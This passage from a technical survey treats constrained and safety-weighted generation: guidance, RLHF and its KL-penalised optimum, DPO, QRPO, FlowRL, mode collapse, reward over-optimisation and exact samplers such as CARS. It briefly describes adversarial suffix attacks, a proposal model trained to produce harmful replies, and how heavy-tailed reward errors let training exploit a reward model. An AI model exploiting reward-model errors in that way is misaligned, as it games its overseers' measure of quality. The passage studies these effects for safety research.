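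| P(unsafe\|y) | Factor for safe images | Factor for negative guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 10,000 |

The correct factor is almost the same for the last two images, since both are very probably harmless. Negative guidance changes their relative probability by a factor of 100. It also gives a certainly unsafe image a factor of 1, when the correct factor is zero. So negative guidance steers away from unsafe content, but its target is not the product of the base model and a safety check. It may remove the swimmers from a beach photograph, and an explicit prompt can still produce an explicit image if the base model gives that image a high enough probability.

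The correct guidance uses the same direction with a strength that changes from image to image. The gradient of log(1 − P) is −P/(1 − P) times the gradient of log P, so the strength should equal the odds that the image will turn out unsafe:

| Chance of an unsafe result from the current noisy image | Correct strength |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

A constant guidance strength is too high for harmless images and too low for dangerous ones. The strength should depend on the odds, but the two scores are not enough to calculate them. The scores give only the gradient of log P, which omits a constant needed to calculate P. The builder has to recover that constant, for instance with a classifier that predicts from a noisy image whether the finished image will be unsafe. The normalisation problem is much smaller here, since the classifier estimates only one probability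 per noisy image, but an error in that probability directly changes the guidance strength.

Approximate guidance can let unsafe images through at any strength, so the system also needs a hard check on the finished image. If passing that check is the only requirement, the simplest method is rejection sampling from the guided model. If guidance raises the share of passing images from 17% to 80%, the average number of tries falls from 5.9 to 1.25. But the accepted images follow the guided model's distribution over allowed images, including its exaggerated features and missing modes. Restoring the original model's proportions would require weighting the guided paths, as SMC does.

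## Training the product into the model with RLHF

The methods so far leave the base model unchanged and require extra computation for every reply. Training instead changes the model's weights in advance, so that ordinary token-by-token generation comes close to the target. The usual recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Fine-tuning then adjusts the language model to increase the reward its replies receive without moving too far from the base model. If this worked perfectly, the network would follow the exact next-token rule, with the prefix values built into its weights.

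### The objective and its optimum

Let π(y|x) be the trained model's probability of output y. For each prompt, training maximises

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π‖base)

Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward model.

To find the optimum with the penalty, take the soft target p(y|x) exp(reward/β)/Z(x) and solve for the reward:

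reward(x,y) = β ln(target(y|x)/p(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The penalty is the average of β ln(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) over outputs drawn from π. Subtracting it from the reward cancels the base probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π‖target)

The first term is the same for every π. The second is zero when π equals the target and negative otherwise, so the optimum is the base model multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised. Any other model scores lower by β times its KL divergence from that target.

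In the two-token example, with a reward of 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones, the scores are:

| Model | KL from base | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Only safe outputs, in base proportions | 1.77 | 0.823 | 0.114 |
| Always "A, safe" | 2.41 | 0.759 | −0.204 |
| Soft target (optimum) | 1.77 at β = 0.1, 0.47 at β = 0.5 | 0.823 | 0.368 |

At β = 0.5, a model that is always safe scores lower than the base model. The optimum leaves 39.8% of outputs unsafe, and further training can't improve on that. To reduce that share, the builder has to lower β or change the reward.

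RLHF can't use a hard factor directly in its target, because KL(π‖target) is infinite if the model gives any probability to a forbidden output, and language models give some probability to almost every output. But *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that with rewards of 0 and 1, the soft target approaches the hard one as β goes to zero.

### Why Z drops out of the gradient

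Training follows the gradient of KL(π‖target), which is the average over outputs drawn from π of

[ln(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) − reward/β + ln Z(x)] × gradient of ln π(y|x)

The probabilities under π always sum to one, so the gradient of ln π averages to zero over draws from π. It still averages to zero when multiplied by a constant such as ln Z(x), so Z drops out and the program needs only the reward and two probabilities for each output it samples. For the same reason, the program can subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of other replies to the same prompt. This makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

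A reward term c(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the target, because it multiplies every output's factor and Z(x) by the same number, exp(c(x)/β). If a reward model scores every reply to a question about explosives three points lower, the target for that question stays the same. To make the model refuse, the reward must rank a refusal above the other replies to that question. This is why comparisons between replies to the same prompt are enough to train on.

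Dividing rewards by a prompt-dependent number changes the target. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, samples a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards. Dividing the reward by s has the same effect as multiplying β by s. With rewards of 0 and 1, s is 0.38 when 17% of outputs are safe and 0.10 when 99% are. Each prompt therefore gets a different effective β, which also changes as the model improves.

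### Where the trained model departs from the target

Training doesn't need Z, but the model can still end up with the wrong distribution, partly because of the direction of the KL divergence. If a model keeps only part of the target, in the right proportions, and that part has probability m under the target, KL(π‖target) is −ln m. Always answering "A, safe" drops almost half of the target but gives a divergence of only 0.64 nats. That lowers J by 0.064 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0006 at β = 0.001, which small errors in the reward could easily outweigh. KL(target‖π), by contrast, would be infinite.

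A dropped mode is also hard to recover. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that the penalty acts only on outputs the model samples. If "B, safe" no longer appears in the samples, the gradient contains no direct information about it.

The network may also be unable to represent the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, fit distributions to a target with two modes. A single Gaussian settled on one mode under KL(π‖target) and spread over both under KL(target‖π). A flexible distribution matched the target under either KL divergence. Language models are flexible, but no efficient token-by-token model can represent some targets, as the logic-puzzle example showed.

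Training also stops early, often after a few hundred updates. The shortfall is β ln Z(x) − J(π), and Z(x) is unknown, so you can't tell from a flattening reward curve how far the model still is from the target.

Training directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output. If bad outputs have a total probability of one in a million, a training run that samples 100,000 outputs has a 90% chance of including no bad ones, but a deployed model may answer billions of requests.

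### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues address this last problem in their 2025 paper with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second language model to find bad outputs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw replies from the main model and make an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.
2. Draw replies from the second model, the proposal. Weight them towards a low-reward target, the main model's distribution times exp(−b × reward), where b is a positive constant.
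3. Lower the main model's probability of these replies in proportion to their weights.
4. Train the proposal to match the low-reward target, which shifts as the main model improves.

The proposal learns by a variant of contrastive twist learning, whose direction of KL penalises missing any kind of bad output.

In the small DistilGPT2 test with two-token outputs, Zhao and colleagues could compute the total probability of a bad output exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.

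Two larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Penalty β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Held-out test | 10,000 prompts, 5 replies each | 2,500 prompts, 4 replies each |
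| Training runs per setup | 10 | 5 |

Each step of RePULSe needs two sets of samples, so the researchers gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return (reward minus penalty) and the share of bad outputs. In the first setting, the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. A version that used the main model as its own proposal did worse there, so the separate proposal seems to help.

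They also attacked the models by optimising a ten-token suffix for each of ten held-out prompts. An attack succeeded if any of 1,000 replies was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, although ten prompts is a small sample.

The held-out tests can't detect one-in-a-million failures. With 10,000 replies per model in the second setting, even a model that gave no bad replies in the test could have a true rate of bad replies of 0.03%. The reward model defines what counts as bad in both training and testing, so the tests miss any harm it doesn't detect. When the penalty was weaker and training was further from convergence, ordinary methods with twice as many updates did better.

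RePULSe also changes the optimum. Its extra loss keeps lowering the probability of bad outputs even when the model already matches the target. This may be desirable, because the soft target can penalise bad outputs only lightly. At β = 2, scoring ten points lower than another reply cuts a reply's relative odds by a factor of only 148. But the result is no longer the base model times exp(reward/β), and the builder has to protect the proposal model from theft or misuse, since its purpose is to write harmful text.

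### Methods that have to deal with Z

The normalising constant Z drops out only when training minimises KL(π‖target) using outputs sampled from the current model. Training on stored replies, or with KL(target‖π), requires another way to handle Z.

#### Cancelling it between two replies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of replies to the same prompt. As Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, explain, subtracting the reward formula for a rejected reply y⁻ from that for a preferred reply y⁺ removes Z(x):

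reward(y⁺) − reward(y⁻) = β ln(target(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − β ln(target(y⁻)/p(y⁻))

DPO assumes that people prefer y⁺ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. It substitutes π for the target on the right-hand side and adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, without a separate reward model or new samples.

Pairs constrain only the odds between the replies in the data. Suppose all pairs in the toy case compare "A, safe" with "A, unsafe". At β = 0.5, a model that gives them probabilities of 4.5% and 5.5% fits the correct difference in reward almost perfectly, even if the remaining 90% goes to "B, unsafe". Matrenok and colleagues describe a similar effect in practice, where methods based on pairs often lower the probability of both replies and so move probability to text that is not in the data.

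#### Choosing a reward with a known Z

Training on single replies requires Z itself, the average of exp(reward/β) over the base model's outputs. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. Most of the average comes from rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which almost never occur.

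Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile, the fraction of base outputs that score no higher. If the original rewards vary continuously, the quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and so

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200. The program estimates the quantiles from a sample of base replies, then trains π to satisfy the reward formula one reply at a time. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model passed 32.7% (±1.0) of tests after QRPO and 30.2% (±1.4) after DPO.

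Using the quantile changes the target, because the factor now depends on an output's rank instead of its original score. This limits the damage a faulty reward model can do, because no output can become more than exp(1/β)/Z times as likely as under the base model, which is about ten times at β = 0.1. But using the rank also limits how safe the target can be. If 83% of base outputs are unsafe, then 18% of the target's outputs are still unsafe at β = 0.1, even with a perfect ranking.

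#### Estimating it from samples

Distributional policy gradients minimise KL(target‖π). Kruszewski and colleagues describe the update, which draws outputs from π and multiplies the gradient of ln π for each by

target(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1

If the model gives an output a tenth of its target probability, that output gets a weight of 9, which raises the probability of neglected modes as long as the model still samples them. Computing the weight requires the target's actual probability, and therefore Z, which the program can estimate by averaging the importance weights of the outputs it has already drawn.

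An error in the estimate of Z changes how much a prompt influences training but doesn't favour any of its outputs, because the −1 averages to zero. For example, an estimate that is twice the true value halves the prompt's influence. Large ratios are a bigger problem because they make training unstable. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the weights at 10 and don't let the estimate of Z fall below 0.0001.

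The simplest way to minimise KL(target‖π) is to collect replies by rejection sampling and fine-tune on them. This needs no estimate of the normalising constant, and the extra draws happen only during training. However, minimising KL in this direction favours covering every output the target allows, so the model may also give some probability to forbidden outputs. A safety system therefore still needs to check the finished reply.

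For rewards of 0 and 1, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates β ln Z(x) by averaging exp(reward/β) over several replies from the base model. This works if some of the replies are good. In the toy case at β = 0.1, the correct value is 0.82, but 15.5% of the time all ten draws are unsafe and the estimate is zero.

#### Learning it for each prompt

Another family of methods trains a small network to predict ln Z(x) from the prompt. For each sampled reply they minimise the trajectory-balance loss, which comes from research on generative flow networks:

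(predicted ln Z(x) + ln(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) − reward/β)²

If the loss is zero for every reply, π equals the target and the prediction is correct. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It reports average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, another standard algorithm, on six mathematics benchmarks, and attributes them to matching a distribution instead of maximising reward.

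But Zhu and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of this loss matches that of KL(π‖target) when the replies come from the current model. The predicted ln Z then acts only as a baseline, and the method has the same optimum as ordinary training with a KL penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) similarly objects that FlowRL still minimises the direction of KL that tends to drop modes. The experiment's baselines used standard settings rather than FlowRL's target, so the gains may come from the target or from other training details.

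A test in *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. When they replaced the predicted ln Z with random numbers, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network that predicts ln Z starts from random weights and has only a few hundred updates to learn. This network also destabilised training. The gradient's size exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps of a FlowRL run, while under GRPO it stayed below 6.2.

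GFlowRL removes the network and replaces ln Z(x) with the average of reward/β − ln(π/p) over the group sampled for each prompt. By the formula for J, the expected value of this average is ln Z(x) − KL(π‖target), so it is too low until the model matches the target, but it still works as a baseline. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with GFlowRL reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points higher than with FlowRL.

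Both methods also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the reply, to keep long replies from dominating. The loss is now zero when ln(π/p) equals the length times (reward/β − ln Z), so a reply's factor depends on its length as well as its reward. Liu and colleagues call the effect mild when replies have similar lengths, but if every reply has 1,000 tokens, the division is equivalent to making β 1,000 times smaller.

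### Does the training or the target lose diversity?

Models often give less varied replies after reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about the cause. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this to the target distribution that training aims for. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one reply 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the base model. A perfectly trained model would therefore almost always give the highest-scoring reply.

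If two outputs have equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's odds between them for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a failure when the base model strongly prefers one correct answer, but the target only preserves an imbalance the base model already had.

Kruszewski and colleagues defend the target and blame KL(π‖target). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and tested it on 200 more. The GRPO-trained model produced far more correct proofs than the base model on the first try, but the base model caught up with 16 tries per problem. For one problem they examined, the GRPO-trained model gave the same proof 16 times.

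This doesn't settle the question, because the standard GRPO run had no KL penalty. At β = 0, every model that always answers correctly is optimal, however varied or repetitive it is. When the researchers added a strong penalty (β = 0.1), the trained model solved nearly as wide a range of problems as it had before training. A better test is their own method, α-DPG, which keeps the target fixed and can be set anywhere between the two directions of KL. Models trained closer to KL(target‖π) solved more problems within 256 tries but were less often right on the first, so the direction matters.

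An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that both explanations are partly right. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2". With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on "1", which the base model preferred, but some settled on "2". The target never reverses the base model's preference between equally rewarded answers, so those runs must have lost "1" during training.

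Other researchers attribute mode collapse to other aspects of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself causes the collapse, and that poor exploration or a weak penalty doesn't fully explain it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) traces it to random errors that accumulate over a long training run and degrade the target. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but somewhat lowers training accuracy.

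The remedy for lost variety depends on its cause. If the rewards are graded and β is tiny, the builder should raise β or give all acceptable replies the same reward. If the rewards are already equal, the target is as varied as the allowed part of the base model, so the builder should change the training method.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a third option, called MARA, which raises the reward of good but unlikely replies until all good replies have the same target probability. MARA kept both "1" and "2" in many runs, and on creative questions to a chat model it improved both quality and most measures of diversity over GRPO. But for a safety filter, MARA removes the main reason for using the product. If a check for harmful content passes both sentences about the origin of potatoes, the target would make the false one as likely as the true one, along with any nonsense that passes.

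### Over-optimisation under a KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps the model near text on which the reward model is reliable, but how well this works depends on the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. Suppose the two are independent over base outputs and each is normal with standard deviation 1. Multiplying by exp(reward/β) then raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, quality and error each rise by two standard deviations, so the replies improve, but only half as much as the reward does. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality improves without limit as β falls if quality and error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and quality has no upper bound.

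The result is different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. A model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality. Suppose the base model writes one bad reply once in a million times, and the reward model gives it 1,000 points when ordinary replies get about 1. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but only 0.08 nats to the KL divergence.

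With heavy-tailed rewards, Z, the average of exp(reward/β), is infinite for every β, so the target distribution doesn't exist. Capping the reward makes Z finite, but a bad reply whose reward reaches the cap can still get most of the target's probability.

The example also shows why a small KL divergence doesn't prove safety. The bad reply became 10,000 times as likely, yet the KL divergence was only 0.08 nats. This is possible because a KL penalty limits only an average over outputs, while best-of-n and quantilizers limit how much more likely any single output can become.

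Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found no clear evidence of heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from the Starling 7B model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence for less than 0.03 points of reward, so training with a KL penalty would be unlikely to favour it. But besides light-tailed rewards, the guarantee requires quality and error to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this. One familiar error is scoring longer replies too highly. Matrenok and colleagues found a strong length bias in models trained with DPO, but not in models trained directly on the scores of a robust reward model.

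### Agents and replies from the world

So far, the model has written every token of the output. An agent's record also includes search results, error messages and people's answers, which the model can't reweight. In the two-token example, suppose that the model chooses A or B and the world then draws the safe or unsafe ending. The target chooses A with probability 52.9% and B with 47.1%. It assumes that a safe ending follows, but the world still gives one only 10% of the time after A and 80% after B. The result is safe in

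0.529 × 0.1 + 0.471 × 0.8 = 43%

of cases, not 100%. Always choosing B would make it safe 80% of the time.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, analyses this error. His framework asks which actions an agent probably took, given that its whole run was optimal. If the world responds at random, this also conditions the world's responses on success, as though the agent could influence them. The agent becomes optimistic and seeks risk. With rewards scaled by β, the two ways of valuing an action with uncertain consequences are

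conditioned on success: β ln(average of exp(reward/β))

fixed world: average reward

Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions under the base model. One always earns 0.8, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. At β = 0.1, an agent conditioned on success chooses the gamble 60% of the time, although its average reward is 0.2. If the outcome probabilities stay fixed, the agent chooses the gamble 0.25% of the time.

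Levine's correction is to keep the world's probabilities fixed and optimise only the agent's choices. For a single action this gives

π(action) ∝ base probability × exp(average reward after the action/β)

This is the exponential rule from token-by-token steering. It is correct only when the world, rather than the model, determines the rest of the output. In the toy case at β = 0.1, a model following this rule chooses A only 0.8% of the time, and 79% of outcomes are safe.

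RLHF applies to this setting if the KL penalty covers only the tokens that the model writes. The formula for the shortfall still holds. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any policy falls short of the optimum by β times the KL divergence between its runs and those of the optimal policy, with later steps discounted. However, the number of samples needed to learn the policy that conditions on success can grow exponentially with the length of the task divided by β.

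Some other training methods need more care in a random world. DPO relies on the reward formula holding for each output separately, so that Z cancels when two outputs are compared. But in a random world one run may score higher than another only because it was lucky, and the formula no longer holds for single runs. Fine-tuning on successful runs has the same flaw. If a builder records agents in the toy world and trains on only the runs that ended safely, 52.9% of the examples open with A. The trained agent copies that choice, and only 43% of its own runs end safely.

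## Exact sampling and when it is affordable

Markov chains and SMC get closer to the target distribution the longer they run, and a trained model may never reach it. Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target from its first output, but each output takes 1/Z tries on average. Several newer methods are designed to reduce that number while keeping the samples exact.

### What "exact" means

A sampler is exact if, after a finite running time, each output it returns has probability target(y|x) of being y, for every possible y. In the two-token example, an exact sampler returns "A, safe" 52.9% of the time. A masked chain or importance sampling only converges to that figure with more computation. Parys and colleagues object that these methods have no principled rule for when to stop.

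A set of exact samples can still differ from the target's proportions by chance. Among 100 samples, the number of "A, safe" outputs averages 53 and typically varies by about 5. The running time of rejection sampling also varies, and may reach hours. If the builder limits the number of tries and has the system refuse when none succeeds, the answers it does return still follow the target exactly. SMC with ten particles does a predictable amount of work, but its error is unknown.

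Whether a sampler is exact also depends on which base distribution the builder intends. Many systems sharpen the model's probabilities (a low "temperature") or drop unlikely tokens. With either setting on, an exact sampler draws from a different target distribution, whose base is the altered model. Parys and colleagues turned both settings off in their tests.

### Constrained adaptive rejection sampling

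Plain rejection sampling doesn't learn from its failures. If the base model opens with a forbidden token 30% of the time, it will do so on the next try too. Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling (CARS), the method of Parys and colleagues, keeps a tree of partial outputs. For each partial output s, the tree holds u(s), the probability that the base model's continuation avoids everything the program has found to be invalid so far. At the start, u is 1 everywhere. The program then repeats these steps:

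1. Draw an output, giving each next token v the probability p(v|x, s) × u(s followed by v)/u(s).
2. At every position along this output, look up which next tokens the grammar forbids, and set u to 0 for each of them.
3. Recompute u for all shorter partial outputs, each as the average of u one token later.
4. Return the output if it is allowed, and otherwise draw again.

Step 1 uses the exact next-token rule with u in place of the prefix value V. u is never below V, because it still includes invalid outputs that the program hasn't discovered. Each u(s) is exactly the average of the values one token later, so the intermediate values cancel, and the program draws a complete output y with probability p(y|x) divided by u for the empty output. That divisor is the same for every allowed output, so their proportions never change, whereas under masking the divisor differs from output to output.

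In the toy case, the first draw is "A, unsafe" 81% of the time. Removing that output lowers u at the root of the tree to 0.19. The next draw opens with A 47.4% of the time and is safe 89.5% of the time. With removal, the first safe output takes 1.9 draws on average instead of 5.9, and never more than three. Whichever draw produces it, the first safe output is "A, safe" with probability 52.9%, and later outputs are independent of it.

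Parys and colleagues illustrate the gain with a grammar for sums of zeros and ones, such as 1+0+1. If the model writes the invalid string 0++, an older method, adaptive rejection sampling, records only this prefix, which has probability 0.45³ ≈ 0.09. CARS also records every token that the grammar forbids at the two earlier positions. Forbidden first tokens have a total probability of 0.3, and forbidden tokens after an opening 0 add 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25. Including the prefix, one failed draw removes about 0.64 of the base model's probability (the paper gives 0.63). The next draw is nearly three times as likely to succeed as the first, compared with 1.1 times under the older method.

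The program can skip the update wherever the grammar check is missing or too slow, and the samples remain exact. An earlier method, ASAp, builds a similar tree but draws each output with a mask, so its outputs follow the target distribution only in the limit, and it can need thousands of draws to get close.

#### Results

In the fuzzing test, Llama-3.1-8B was used to generate 100 valid starting inputs for each of three programs, with at most 2,000 draws. Plain and adaptive rejection sampling reached this limit on all three before producing enough inputs. The table shows how many lines of code the inputs reached after an hour of fuzzing.

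| Input format | Draws, CARS | Lines, CARS | Lines, chain with 10 rounds | Lines, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 130 | 3,230 | 3,100 | 2,870 |
| SQL | 1,004 | 22,456 | 21,041 | 20,726 |
| XML | 440 | 7,984 | 7,964 | 7,117 |

Masking needs 100 draws and the chain needs 1,000. CARS reached more lines than masking in every setting it completed, including those with two other models. Its lead over the chain is less certain, because with Qwen2.5-7B the chain reached slightly more lines for both JSON and SQL.

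For molecules, CARS needed 183 draws to get 100 valid outputs, adaptive rejection sampling 220 and plain rejection sampling 793. A chemistry program could parse 87% of the molecules from CARS, 79% from the chain and 70% from masking. CARS scored 0.60 and the chain 0.51 on how easily a chemist could make the molecules. Part of that gap may be noise, because the exact methods all sample from the same distribution, yet their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.60.

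Translating questions into SQL queries was easier. Plain rejection sampling needed 2.1 draws per question, and CARS needed 1.1. The exact methods answered 57% to 58% of questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for masking. The chain and an SMC method came within about a percentage point of the exact methods but used ten draws per question.

#### Where the tree stops helping

In an early version of the SQL fuzzing test, every file had to contain a timeout directive that was not in the prompt and is rare in ordinary SQL. Fewer than 0.1% of CARS's draws were valid, and it never reached 100 valid files. When the model almost never writes a valid output, removing invalid ones doesn't raise the success rate enough.

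CARS also gains little when invalid outputs don't share an opening. Parys and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a certain token at position 20. Each failure provides information about only one 19-token opening, which has a tiny probability, and the next draw fails after a different one. A ban on the word "malaria" in ordinary prose has the same problem, because many different sentences can lead up to the word.

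The tree took only 4% of the running time, but it can use a lot of memory. The median was 431 megabytes, but one planning task needed 285 gigabytes. Parys and colleagues prove that the expected probability removed per draw never increases, so early draws help most. A builder can therefore freeze the tree once it stops improving, and the samples stay exact. For the planning task, freezing it after 100 samples would have limited the memory to about 2.5 gigabytes and kept at least 70% of the improvement.

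Each tree works for only one prompt, because the base model's probabilities change with the prompt. A fuzzing system that generates hundreds of outputs per prompt therefore benefits much more than a chat system that generates one.

### Adding up every continuation

CARS finds prefix values by trial and error, but a program can calculate them if the rule and the model are simple enough. A finite automaton must be able to check the rule. It reads the output one token at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Checking a ban on two Xs in a row takes three states: the last token was not X, the last token was X, and the rule is broken.

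Suppose a very simple model writes X with probability 0.2 at every position, whatever came before. Let f(k) be the probability of finishing k more tokens without breaking the rule if the last token was not X, and g(k) the same probability if it was X. Both are 1 when no tokens are left, and

f(k) = 0.8 × f(k−1) + 0.2 × g(k−1)

g(k) = 0.8 × f(k−1)

For three tokens, Z = f(3) = 0.928. A 100-token output takes 200 of these short sums instead of one sum with 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The results of these sums are also the prefix values, so the exact rule picks X as the first token with probability 0.2 × 0.8/0.928 = 17.2%.

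This works because the model, like the automaton, has bounded memory. A neural language model doesn't, so a simple rule isn't enough. An automaton could easily check the length rule in Pachet and Roy's hardness proof.

#### A stand-in for the language model

Dang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simpler model to look ahead. A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and generates one token from each, so its future depends only on its current hidden state. They trained HMMs with up to 16,384 hidden states on about two million samples from Llama-3.1-8B, then multiplied the HMM by the automaton. Each state of the product pairs a hidden state with an automaton state, and a backward calculation like the one above gives its normaliser.

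The product samples exactly from the HMM restricted to allowed outputs if the automaton is deterministic, so that each output follows only one path through it. In a nondeterministic automaton, an output can have several accepting paths, and the product multiplies its probability by the number of those paths. Nondeterministic automata are often necessary because they can be much smaller. For an SQL grammar, the nondeterministic automaton that reads single characters had 7,999 states, while the deterministic one had 57,263. The nondeterministic automaton that reads tokens had 31,858 states, and the program ran out of memory while building the deterministic version.

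The HMM only roughly approximates the language model, so Dang and colleagues use the product as a proposal for SMC. The importance weights correct for the HMM's errors and for multiple paths, but the combined method is exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

They compared it with the ordinary mask and a length-aware mask on 500 text-to-SQL questions. The length-aware mask requires that a valid completion fit in the remaining space.

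| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Length-aware mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| HMM product | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle, nothing corrects the HMM's errors, and accuracy falls. With eight particles, the length-aware mask does as well without an HMM. Each figure could vary by about two points by chance.

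On 1,000 function-calling tasks, where the model had to request a tool in JSON, the ordinary mask reached 69.7% with 16 particles, while the largest HMM reached 70.5% with four. About 5% of outputs under the ordinary mask broke the format even with 16 particles, but none did under the other two proposals.

Generation with the HMM product took 3 to 10 times as long per token as running the model without constraints, compared with about 1.1 times for either mask. A builder could use the extra time for more particles. The HMM is more useful when valid completions exist but are improbable, because a mask treats all valid completions alike.

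### Exact steps in diffusion language models

At each step, a diffusion language model draws a token for every blank separately and keeps some of them, so the tokens it keeps can conflict. For example, if the output must be a number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but drawing the two characters separately can give "..", which is not a number.

Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, sample exactly from the product of these separate predictions, restricted to sequences that the automaton accepts. The predictions don't depend on each other, so the backward calculation works without an HMM. Working one position at a time more than doubled the running time. Their faster version first draws the automaton's state at the middle of the text, then fills in the two halves in parallel, repeating the process within each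 half. This reduced the extra time to 4%.

The table gives accuracy for the model Dream-7B, both when it draws tokens at random and when it always takes the most probable ones:

| Task | Random, unconstrained | Random, constrained | Most probable, unconstrained | Most probable, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 22.3% | 69.0% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls in Python | 2.8% | 67.8% | 22.4% | 69.7% |
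| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 4.7% | 91.9% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Text-to-SQL | 15.5% | 52.1% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Symbolic mathematics | 15.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

The method helps most where the model can produce the right answer but gets the format wrong. Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 53.6% to 100%, but that was because the automaton accepted only correct calculations that reached the target number.

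#### What the product leaves out

The sampling is exact within each step, but the finished texts don't follow the model's distribution restricted to the rule. Dang and Ermon acknowledge that sampling from that distribution is intractable. Their algorithm renormalises at every step and carries no weights forward, so it can make the same kind of error as masking.

Suppose a diffusion model has learned the two-token example perfectly and fills in the first token before the second. With both positions blank, it predicts A with probability 90% and, separately, a safe ending with probability 17%. The rule concerns only the ending, so A keeps its 90%. Once A is in place, the next step forces the safe ending. "A, safe" therefore gets 90% instead of 52.9%, the same result as under masking.

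If the model fills in the ending first, the rule forces a safe ending. The model then predicts A with probability 0.09/0.17 = 52.9%, which is the target probability. The error therefore depends on the order in which the program fills in tokens. In practice, the program first fills in the positions where the model is most confident, which doesn't guarantee an order that avoids the error.

### Why no method handles every rule

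The logic-puzzle example showed that no efficient token-by-token model can match some targets. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove the related result that, for some distributions with easily computed scores, even approximating the next-token probabilities is NP-hard.

More training can't remove the obstacle, because even with the best possible parameters, a model that generates text token by token would need a parameter count that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly even with a compact table of precomputed hints, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

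Lin and colleagues list three alternatives to ordinary language models, each with a different drawback. Energy-based models, which score whole texts without normalising, can't be sampled quickly. Models with hidden variables can't score texts quickly, and lookup tables are unmanageably large. The safe target is an energy-based model, and CARS builds part of a lookup table for a single prompt.

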